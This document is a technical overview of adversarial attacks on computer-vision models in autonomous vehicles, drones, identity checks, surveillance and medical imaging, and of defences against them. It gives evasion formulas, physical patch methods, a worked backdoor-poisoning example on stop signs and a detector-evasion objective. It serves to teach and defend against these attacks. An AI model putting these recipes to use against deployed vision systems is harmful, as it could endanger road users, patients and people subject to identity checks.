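# Security and privacy of machine learning in autonomous vehicles, robots and computer vision

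## How image-recognition models work and how they are attacked

Computer vision is the branch of machine learning that turns images into descriptions a program can act on, such as the name of an object, its position or the identity of a face. Cars, drones, warehouse robots, passport gates, surveillance networks and hospitals use it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. Unlike ordinary software, vision models learn their behaviour from data, so a person who controls part of the training data, or part of the scene in front of the camera, can change a model's output without touching its code. A trained model also retains traces of its training data, which an outsider can sometimes use to learn about the people in that data.

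### From pixels to labels and boxes

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs in total. These are usually on a scale from 0 to 1. An image classifier passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per class ("stop sign", "speed limit sign"), and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The class with the largest number becomes the label, and that number is the confidence score.

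Training sets the weights. A training program runs labelled images through the network and measures the error with a formula called the loss, which is high when the correct label gets a low score. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure does not guarantee that a confident answer is correct. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made a network misclassify 89.4% of a set of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

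An object detector must find an unknown number of objects in an image and locate each one. For every object it outputs a class, a rectangle (the bounding box) and a confidence score. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current member of YOLO, the most widely deployed family of real-time detectors in industry. A shared network first extracts visual features. For an image of 640 × 640 pixels, one output branch then predicts four numbers for a box and one score per class at each of 8,400 positions. These positions form three grids, of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, which cover objects of different sizes.

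Most of those candidates are background or duplicates. Detectors discard those whose confidence falls below a threshold, as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) explains, and then commonly apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the best box in each overlapping cluster. YOLO26's default branch learns to produce a single box per object, so it skips non-maximum suppression. It outputs at most 300 detections, each with six numbers that give the box, the confidence and the class.

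An attacker can hide a pedestrian from a detector by pushing the confidence score of every candidate box on that person below the threshold, without making the detector label the person as something else. This is still harder than fooling a classifier, because the attack has to work on many overlapping boxes at several scales at once.

### From perception to movement

In a car or robot, other software uses the detector's output. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the chain of steps that dominated driving research for more than two decades. Cameras, radar, satellite positioning and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) provide raw data. Perception uses the data to work out which objects are nearby, where they are and how fast they are moving. Localisation estimates the vehicle's own position, often against a detailed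 map. Prediction forecasts the paths of other road users over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path for the vehicle, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. Many systems also combine data from several sensors into one estimate, which is called sensor fusion.

The parts of an autonomous machine's software run at different speeds. In a drone example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), object detection handles about 30 camera frames a second, the planner produces about 10 plans, the flight controller runs around 200 cycles, and a 3D map of the surroundings may update only twice. Each part works from the latest output of the others. A wrong detection in one frame may therefore be replaced before the planner reads it, but an error that enters the map can persist for half a second or longer. The result of an attack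 on a single still image is therefore weak evidence of how the attack would affect a moving machine.

Developers have begun to replace the separate modules with one network that maps sensor input to driving commands, as Tesla did in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Such systems often keep internal stages for perception and prediction. They count as "end-to-end", according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), because developers train the stages together for the final driving behaviour. This also helps an attacker who has a copy of the network, because the gradient runs from the steering command all the way back to the pixels.

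*Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025), a review of 237 papers, argues that perception errors rarely stay isolated. Planning and control use the perception output with little human checking, and sensor fusion or path planning can amplify an error. This argument is based on how the components connect and doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. Researchers therefore distinguish model-level success, where an attack causes an error in one model's output, from system-level success, where it causes the whole product to act wrongly.

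### The families of attack

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy AI 100-2, whose current edition was published in March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage they target, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. The table uses its categories for models that classify or detect.

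| Attack | Stage | What the attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training | Part of the training data or its labels | The trained model misbehaves, either generally or on chosen images |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Training data, and later an image with the trigger in it | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears, then the attacker's chosen output |
| Evasion | Use | The input | A wrong output for an altered image or scene |
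| Model extraction (theft) | Use | Queries to the model | Details of the model's design or parameters, or a working imitation |
| Privacy attacks on training data | Use | Queries, sometimes the model itself | Information about the records behind the model |

NIST uses some terms differently from everyday usage. Its "poisoning" also covers direct tampering with a model's parameters, called model poisoning. An adversarial example is "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" once the model is in use, so a poisoned training image does not count as one. NIST classes model theft as a privacy attack, along with membership inference (finding out whether a given record was in the training data), because researchers in this field use "privacy" to mean keeping the model secret as well as protecting the people in its data. Since June 2025, NIST's publication page for Vassilev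 and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on a page of the attack index, so readers who cite the taxonomy's identification codes should check for corrections.

Backdoors are the only attacks in the taxonomy that require control of data both during training and afterwards. In the first example, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image containing the patch. If an attacker cannot change labels, for instance because the victim does its own labelling, "clean-label" versions of the attack still work, though they typically need more poisoned images.

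To poison a model, an attacker needs influence over someone else's training process. The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, none of them a vision system. All three kept learning from material that outsiders submitted. Driving models that developers retrain on recordings from customers' cars are somewhat exposed in the same way, although an attacker would have to stage scenes that the developer's software then selects for training.

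Research on attacking machine learning is older than deep learning. Kearns and Li published an early case of evasion in 1988, and in 2004 two groups showed that spammers could evade simple spam filters. The first known poisoning attack, from 2006, corrupted a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2013, groups led by Szegedy and Biggio independently found that adversarial examples can be constructed efficiently using gradients, and Szegedy's group demonstrated them on deep image classifiers.

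### Evasion as a search

Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *L* the loss. The attacker looks for a change *d* that solves

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*) subject to |*dᵢ*| ≤ *e* for every input *i*

The limit *e*, commonly 8/255, keeps the change small, and the altered values must also stay between 0 and 1. Ordinary images store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this limit allows a shift of up to eight levels, about 3% of the range, which people rarely notice. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label maximises the score of that label instead.

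The tool for the search is the one that trained the model. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves downhill; the attacker takes the gradient with respect to the pixels and moves uphill. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

*d* = *e* · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the full limit, in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent, take many smaller steps and bring the total change back within the limit after each step.

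A linear model shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose the score for "stop sign" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 inputs and the average weight has a size of 0.001. The attacker lowers each input with a positive weight by *e* and raises each input with a negative weight by *e*. All the small effects then point the same way, and the score moves by

150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

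If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, a drop of 4.7 divides the odds by more than 100. A model that gave "stop sign" a probability of 90% now gives it about 8%.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its effects mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, random signs would typically move the score by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less than the attack. A model can therefore handle grainy pictures well and still fail against an attacker, so testing it with random noise does not show that it is secure. The formula also shows that the shift grows with the number of inputs, and so with image size, even when the change to each input stays fixed. On real data, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They used a much larger *e* of 0.25, but the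 digits stay readable because they are almost purely black and white.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly, but that explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it and found that networks are markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The figure of 4.7 therefore illustrates how tiny changes add up, but it does not predict how any particular network will behave. The attack works whatever the explanation. A later explanation is that models rely on patterns that help predict the label but do not match human perception.

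### What the attacker knows

The gradient calculation assumes a white-box attacker, one with full knowledge of the model. Few real attackers have this knowledge, but testers assume it because it reveals the worst case. A fair test of a defence also uses an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of that defence.

A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input and observing how the scores change. If they include only the final label, the attacker can still search along the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They use "gray-box" for cases between black-box and white-box, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights.

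A transfer attack can work without querying the target. The attacker builds a substitute model, attacks it with full knowledge of how it works, and uses the resulting image on the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes, but the images fool the target less often than they fool the substitute. The digit network that failed on 89.4% of the images made against it failed on 40.9% of those made against a second network, which had been trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. Model theft matters for the same reason, because an attacker with a stolen copy can attack a black-box model almost as if it were a white-box one.

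Attackers in the field may not use optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain about and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation.

### Why a printed attack is a different problem

A digital attack sets exact pixel values, so the attacker needs access to the image after the camera has recorded it. Someone who can only place an object in the scene cannot set pixels exactly. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) lists factors that change how a printed pattern appears in the image: camera position and properties, lighting, objects in the way, and bending of the printed surface. Printers also reproduce colours inexactly. Changes of a few levels per pixel rarely survive these distortions,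 and several early studies found that adversarial images stopped working after minor changes of viewpoint.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered by building those conditions into the search. Their method, Expectation over Transformation, draws random transformations *t* (rotations, distances, lighting, camera noise) from a chosen range *T* and looks for an altered image *x′* that works on average across them:

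maximise the average over *t* of [ log *P*(*y*ₜₐᵣ | *t*(*x′*)) − λ · *D*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*)) ]

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to the attacker's target label *y*ₜₐᵣ, *D* measures the visible difference from the original, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. For solid objects, *t* includes rendering a textured 3D shape from some angle.

In simulation, the classifier gave 1,000 flat images the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of random views on average, and 200 textured 3D models in 83.4%. The physical test used two objects printed in colour, each photographed 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and correctly in 2. It labelled a baseball as "espresso", the attacker's target, in 59 photographs and correctly in 10. These results come from white-box attacks on one public classifier that processed single photographs,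 and no detector or vehicle was tested.

An attack that must work in a wider range of conditions needs a larger change, and 3D objects generally need larger changes than flat images. Many physical attacks are therefore visible. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that causes an error when it is in view; the attacker limits its area but puts few limits on its colours. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes how Eykholt and colleagues simulated changes of distance, angle and light, then put black and white stickers on road signs. Passers-by may notice such a pattern, but it only has to look harmless, like graffiti or a worn sticker, while the attack lasts.

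## How the threat differs between cars, drones, identity checks, surveillance and hospitals

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how, and what would follow. Security teams write one before they choose defences, because a defence that suits a passport gate may be useless on a road. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual academic form, which covers the attacker's knowledge, capabilities (what the attacker can alter) and goal. The goal may be to make the system unusable (an attack on availability), to cause particular wrong outputs while the system keeps working (integrity), or to extract the model or its training data (confidentiality). Grosse and colleagues would also include the attacker's costs, since attackers act only when the benefit exceeds the cost.

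For a system that relies on cameras, six questions cover this ground:

1. Who gains from an error?
2. What can the attacker touch?
3. What does the attacker know?
4. How long must the attack last?
5. Who would notice?
6. What does an error cost?

The first answer narrows all the others. For example, a protester who wants robotaxis off the streets only has to stop a car, which takes much less knowledge than steering one. The table gives typical answers for five settings, judged from how each system operates rather than from counts of incidents.

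| Setting | Who gains | What they can touch | What they know | How long it must last | Who notices | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Protesters, vandals, people who stage crashes for money | Signs, road surface, objects and signals near the car | Mostly how the cars behave in public | Seconds, at changing distances | Passengers, remote staff, other drivers | From a blocked lane to a death |
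| Drones and mobile robots | Thieves, people avoiding observation, military opponents | Obstacles, ground patterns, positioning signals | Little, unless they capture a machine | Seconds, from changing heights and angles | Perhaps nobody, if no operator is watching | Lost machine or cargo, injury to bystanders |
| Face recognition at identity checks | Impostors after money or entry | Their own appearance; in remote checks, also the video feed | Whether each attempt passed | One attempt, with retries | A guard at a gate; often nobody online | Fraud, or a rightful user locked out |
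| Surveillance and plate reading | Suspects, toll evaders, people protecting their privacy | Clothing, face coverings, number plates | Almost nothing, and they get no feedback | As long as they are in view, across several cameras | Passers-by, or staff who review footage | A missed suspect, or a wrongful stop or fine |
| Medical imaging | Insiders committing fraud or sabotage, extortionists | Image files, patient records, perhaps training data | Possibly the model's output on every image | One reading, though an altered file stays on record | A doctor who compares the scan with other evidence | Missed disease or needless treatment |

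### Why the answers differ

A roadside attacker has only a few seconds to fool each moving car. If a camera on a car travelling at 50 km/h can read a sign from 50 metres away, the car passes the sign 3.6 seconds later. At 30 frames a second, the camera takes about 108 pictures in that time. The sign becomes five times as wide in the image as the car moves from 50 to 10 metres away. A pattern that works in only a few of those frames may have no effect. However, a sticker stays in place, so every passing car encounters it, though the person who put it there cannot see any model's output.

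An impostor at an identity check can retry. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, three attempts would succeed at least once 14% of the time, and twenty attempts 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a poor mask may fail every time and an impostor learns from each rejection. Limiting the number of attempts therefore makes an identity check safer, but there is no equivalent limit for attacks on the road. The rewards can also be large. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, cites an attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system that led to losses of over $77 million.

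At a hospital, an insider with access to the image archive can edit files directly. Small pixel changes that rarely work through a camera become usable, because printing, lighting and viewing angle no longer matter. The insider could also do as much harm without them, by swapping two patients' scans or changing a written report. Hospitals can address all of these attacks by restricting who can edit files and logging each edit.

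People who avoid surveillance may have a lawful reason, such as meeting a journalistic source or hiding from a violent former partner. They are called "attackers" because they try to evade the camera, whether or not they are doing anything wrong. An operator who treats every failed match as hostile will also inconvenience people who are just wearing a scarf. Evading plate readers is different because many countries make it an offence to obscure or alter a number plate. A driver who copies someone else's plate also causes that person to receive the fine.

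An attack on a drone's camera must work while the drone moves, as with a car, and also as its height and tilt change. *Beyond Crash* (2026) cites research on printed patches that hide objects from a drone, turn it off its heading or interfere with its obstacle avoidance. An attacker may instead send false satellite-positioning signals. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues consider industry defences against this threat relatively mature. An opponent who recovers a crashed military drone may also get the model it runs. Few strangers come near a warehouse robot, so its threat model should start with staff and contractors.

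### A robotaxi, worked through

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, provide a structure for the driving row. They matched sixteen known points of attack on biometric recognition systems to the parts of a vehicle's vision system, grouped the results into three attack surfaces (the parts an attacker can target), and assigned eight kinds of attack to those surfaces.

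| Surface | What it includes | Attacks | Access typically needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Training, test, calibration and stored operating data | Poisoning; data theft | Privileged access to the data pipeline, or a way in through an insider, phishing or malware |
| Model | Parameters, program logic, settings and the computer that runs them | Extraction; membership inference; logic corruption (tampering with the model, including backdoors); side-channel attacks (inferring secrets from timing or power use) | Repeated queries for the first two; privileged access or long physical proximity for most of the rest |
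| Input | Sensor readings and messages from outside | Evasion; man-in-the-middle (altering data in transit) | Line of sight to a sensor, or an exposed communication link |

The people who gain when a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, makes an error include protesters, vandals, drivers who compete for the same fares, and anyone hoping to claim compensation for a staged crash. A rival company might want the model itself. Few of these people need a collision. *Beyond Crash* cites research showing that harmless-looking conditions can make a cautious planner stop repeatedly, which would satisfy an attacker who wants the service to fail.

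Strangers can attack a self-driving car only through what its sensors detect. Gupta and Passerone list 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars on Waymo's sixth-generation system. They rate the skill needed to attack a camera as low, a LiDAR unit as medium and a radar as medium to high. A camera attack can use a printed patch, for instance, while a LiDAR attack takes a calibrated laser. Hiding a real pedestrian may require deceiving several sensors at once, whereas one convincing false obstacle may be enough to make the car brake. Much depends on how the car combines sensor data. If it merges the data early, an error from one sensor can affect the combined result; if it interprets each sensor's data separately first, it can cross-check the results more easily. Tesla's cars have 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR, so they need a separate threat model.

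A stranger knows little about the model in an autonomous car. Passengers and bystanders can see the car brake and turn, but they cannot submit images to the model and read its confidence scores. This makes extraction and membership inference hard for them, because both attacks rely on repeated queries. They could still use a public detector to build a transfer attack, and an employee or contractor may know far more about the model.

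How long an attack must last depends on its goal. A false obstacle may need to persist for about a second to cause hard braking, while an attacker who wants to keep the car stopped must keep the obstruction in place. The car's cameras record anyone who approaches, and remote staff will notice a stopped vehicle. A person who alters a sign at night, before any car arrives, is less likely to be seen.

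An error can cause anything from a lost fare to a death, and an attacker who reaches the model can affect many vehicles through one compromised component. Gupta and Passerone conclude that the input surface is the most exposed in practice and that logic corruption is the most direct safety risk among attacks on the model. A robotaxi company should therefore expect frequent, low-effort interference on the street, and guard its training and update systems against a rarer attack that could reach the whole fleet. This ranking is based on the access and effort each attack requires, not on incident records. The eight attacks do not include plain obstruction, and Gupta and Passerone list only an indirect effect on availability for evasion.

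### What has happened to vehicles

Research papers often use "real-world" for experiments outside a computer. Gupta and Passerone's "real-world demonstrations" include altered traffic signs, false LiDAR obstacles and patterned clothing, all by researchers. Some experiments involve products on sale. UC Irvine (2025) reports that its researchers found low-cost attacks that hide traffic signs from some consumer vehicles and make others detect signs that don't exist. This is much stronger evidence than a test on a research model, but it is still a demonstration by researchers.

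A brief search in December 2026 found research on adversarial patterns that target vehicles, but no documented case of anyone using one maliciously. Such an attack could be mistaken for an ordinary perception error, so attacks may have happened without being reported.

People have, however, attacked driverless cars many times by simpler means. The Associated Press (2020) reported that, according to police in Tempe, Arizona, a former vehicle operator swerved towards a Waymo vehicle in January 2020 in an apparent attempt to cause a collision. The Waymo vehicle was in manual mode, so the case is not evidence about its perception, but it shows why a list of possible attackers should include former staff and contractors. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes how the activist group Safe Street Rebel disabled robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023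 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. SFist's *Alleged Waymo Slasher Charged With Slashing the Tires* (2024) covers a man accused of 17 tyre slashings in three days, which the cars' cameras recorded. In August 2025, prosecutors charged another man with four counts of vandalism against Waymo vehicles, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025).

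The latest series of attacks took place in Denver, where Waymo began offering rides in September 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man who stops his Toyota in front of a Waymo car, traps it with orange traffic cones, and throws eggs at it. The cars stay put because their software treats cones as marking areas they must not enter. Waymo counts at least 30 egg attacks, and its investigator reported seven of them to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), which quotes a report from Wired. The company took the cars out of service for cleaning, at a cost of about $2,000.

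Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Denver police have photographs and video of the man and have traced his car to a company that leases vehicles to rideshare drivers. Nobody has established his motive, though the link to rideshare driving might suggest a grievance about competition. By December 3 prosecutors had not charged him, because they saw no damage and so doubted that he had committed a crime, but officials were still looking for a legal way to stop him.

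The Denver attack uses real cones, and the cars respond to them as designed. It requires no machine learning and apparently no perception error. A more robust detector would not help, because it would still recognise the cones. Any technical remedy would have to change how the car behaves when someone boxes it in, or how quickly staff can free it, without making it drive through real roadworks.

Such a record has to distinguish tests from attacks. MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) explains that ATLAS case studies come from either real attacks or realistic red-team exercises, in which a team plays the attacker. For example, PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* is labeled "Exercise". MITRE's own team attacked a commercial face-identification service in ten steps, some of which were ordinary hacking, such as finding valid accounts.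 ATLAS users can now also filter techniques by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones, according to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026).

### How threat models go wrong

Research on attacks often assumes that attackers have more access than real attackers have. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their systems with the assumptions behind six widely studied attacks. All six attacks were relevant in practice, but poisoning studies assumed that the attacker controlled an unrealistically large share of the training data, and studies of black-box evasion assumed too many queries. Respondents' knowledge of AI security made no difference to how exposed their systems were. Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts, and the survey covered AI of all kinds, so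 its results are only a rough guide to vision systems.

In the survey, companies generally let outsiders both query a model and see its outputs, or allow neither. Cameras in public places are an exception, because anyone can put an object in front of a car's camera but nobody outside the company sees the model's scores. A threat model for a vehicle should therefore record access to inputs and access to outputs separately.

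The success rate of a white-box test is a worst case and doesn't measure the likelihood of a real attack. But white-box access is more plausible for a product built on a downloadable detector such as YOLO, because an attacker can download and study the same starting weights.

A threat model can also go wrong by leaving out attacks that don't involve machine learning. A robotaxi that passes every test against adversarial patches could still be stopped by a traffic cone. It helps to start from the attacker's goal and list the easiest ways to achieve it before considering attacks on the model. For someone trying to evade a plate reader, that list would start with covering the plate in mud or using a stolen one.

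## Hardening an image model and testing whether the defence holds

A team whose threat model includes attacks on the vision model can defend it in the training data, in the training procedure, in the image before the model processes it, and in how the system combines several outputs into one answer. Every defence takes labour or computing, reduces accuracy, or adds delay. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues score defences for autonomous systems on whether they run in real time, cope with new attacks, give results that people can interpret, and use few resources. Of the papers they reviewed, 115 deal mainly with defences, and only 33 of those are specific to autonomous systems. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models that label single pictures.

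### Checking the training data

Hardening an image model starts with the training data, where an attacker can plant a backdoor. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark with 26,640 training images and 12,630 test images in 43 classes. Suppose an attacker adds 266 pictures of stop signs, about 1% of the training set, each with a small yellow square on the sign and the label "speed limit 80". The trained model still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, and its test accuracy looks normal because no test image contains the square. Anyone who puts a matching yellow sticker on a stop sign can then make the model read it as "speed limit 80".

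Provenance records limit who can add such pictures. For each batch of images, the team records the source, the labeller and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. A hash proves only that a file has not changed since the team recorded it, so it cannot detect images that were already bad when they arrived. The record should also cover downloaded models. The better of Saxena and colleagues' two sign classifiers started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection. Weights from an untrusted source can carry a backdoor that no check of the team's own images would find.

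To check the labels, a second person relabels a random sample of images. If 1% of the labels are false, a sample of 300 images contains at least one of them 95% of the time. If the attacker needs only 27 images (0.1%), the chance drops to 26%. It makes sense to sample more heavily from outside suppliers and from classes where an error is dangerous, such as stop signs. Clean-label poisoning passes this check because its labels are correct.

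Backdoor screening looks for the effect of the trigger. One common approach compares the network's internal features for all images that share a label. The 266 altered stop signs would probably form a cluster apart from the real speed-limit signs. Another approach tests the finished model by searching, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images of every other class to that class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. An attacker who knows the screening method can design a trigger to evade it, for instance one spread thinly over the whole image. These checks take staff time and some computing before release, but they don't slow the product down or make it less accurate.

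### Adversarial training

A model trained on clean data is still open to evasion. Adversarial training reduces this weakness by training on attacked images. With θ for the model's weights and the other symbols as before, the training program solves

minimise over θ the average of [ max over |*dᵢ*| ≤ *e* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *d*), *y*) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging change to each image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. The program attacks a batch of images, updates the weights, and then attacks the next batch using the new weights. If the search takes ten steps, each update needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one, but the finished model runs as fast as before.

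The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. All are on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the most robust model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones, with *e* at 8/255. The best ordinary model labels 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many errors on them.

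Results are worse on ImageNet, whose pictures are larger and fall into 1,000 classes. Even with *e* halved to 4/255, Bunzel's 30 ImageNet models average 46.69% accuracy under attack. They average 73.12% on unaltered images, where the best ordinary model reaches 91%. Part of that gap arises because robust models often use older network designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same design, they lose 8.5 percentage points on average. The newest models compared date from 2024, so later ones may do better.

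Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reduced an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0.78% with smooth changes that shift neighbouring pixels together. These changes can alter a single pixel by more than 8/255 and still be hard to see. A sticker changes few pixels but by a large amount, so a team defending against stickers has to train on images with stickers.

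### Cleaning the input and detecting attacks

A team that cannot retrain its model can alter each image before the model receives it. Simple filters blur the picture, compress it, reduce the number of colour levels or add random noise to try to destroy the attacker's precise pattern. They need little computation, but they give little protection once the attacker knows which filter is in place. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports tests on AI agents that read pictures of web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who did not know about the defence and 8.3% against attackers who did. With added noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

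Diffusion-based cleaning is a more elaborate method that uses a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images by removing noise in many small steps. The cleaner adds enough noise to the input to obscure the attacker's pattern, then uses the model to remove the noise. The amount of noise matters because too little leaves part of the attack intact, while too much destroys the details that identify the object.

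DiffPure, the best-known cleaner of this type, originally reached a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Kassis and colleagues attacked it with the same limit on pixel changes but calculated the gradients correctly. They also cleaned each image ten times, because the random noise makes every cleaning different, and counted the attack as successful if any of the ten results was wrong. Robust accuracy was 17.19% by this measure and 39.45% when the system took a majority vote over the ten results. Their smooth attack reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to at most 3.13%, even against a majority vote over 128 cleanings.

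A newer cleaner, *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), has done much better so far. It adjusts the image step by step towards the diffusion model's estimates of the clean picture at several noise levels. One version reached 88.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack with approximate gradients, compared with 66.01% for the best adversarially trained model in the same table. A stronger attack, which followed the whole cleaning process, cut the simplest version from 88.27% to 71.09%. A version that also uses a learned model of typical attack patterns kept 87.5% against that attack and 90.1% against the smooth attack of Kassis and colleagues. These last two tests used only 128 and 64 images, so chance could move the results by six or seven points. DiffPure's figure also looked good until other researchers attacked it. TARO also slows the system because it runs the diffusion model many times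 per image.

A team can also try to detect attacks and reject the input. A simple detector classifies the image before and after blurring and raises an alarm if the labels differ. If the detector outputs an alarm score *D*, an attacker who knows about it adds that score to the search:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*) − *c* · *D*(*x* + *d*)

The constant *c* sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying undetected. Carlini and Wagner used this general approach to evade all ten detection methods they examined, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

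False alarms are the main drawback of detection. At 30 frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags one frame in a thousand raises 108 false alarms an hour. An identity check can require another photo after an alarm, but a moving car has to keep driving using other information, such as its memory of earlier signs or a cross-check against other sensors.

### Guarantees from random noise

The evidence for all of these defences comes from tests, and a test shows only that one particular attack failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Randomized smoothing is the certified method that scales best to large networks. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label.

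Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer cannot change as long as the total change to the image is shorter than

*R* = (*s*/2) · (*F*⁻¹(*p*_A) − *F*⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the noise, *F* is the normal distribution function and *F*⁻¹ is its inverse. *p*_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all inputs. With *s* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, *F*⁻¹(*p*_A) is about 1.28 and *F*⁻¹(*p*_B) is about −1.28, so *R* is about 0.64.

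The proof considers the worst case. Adding a change of length *r* to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by *r*. With two labels, the most harmful classifier consistent with the known probabilities has a flat boundary at right angles to that shift. For this classifier, the probability of the top label falls from *p*_A to *F*(*F*⁻¹(*p*_A) − *r*/*s*). In the example, it reaches one half at *r* = 0.64, and beyond that point the majority could flip. The proof holds for any network because it doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

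The guarantee doesn't cover a sticker that completely changes a 20 × 20 colour patch. Such a sticker can change 20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200 values by up to 1 each, so the length of the change can reach √1,200, or about 34.6, which is 54 times the guaranteed 0.64. More samples would not close the gap. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, the team could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that *p*_A is above 0.99993, which gives an *R* of about 1.9. To reach 34.6, the noise level would have to be about 9. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would leave nothing of the picture. The guarantee also doesn't cover the standard digital attack, which changes every input of a 224 × 224 image by 8/255, a change with a length of about 12.

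On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test images against changes of length 0.5, and for 12% against changes of length 3. Certifying against larger changes requires more noise, which cut ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) eases this trade-off by choosing a noise level for each image, but requires about 60% more computation.

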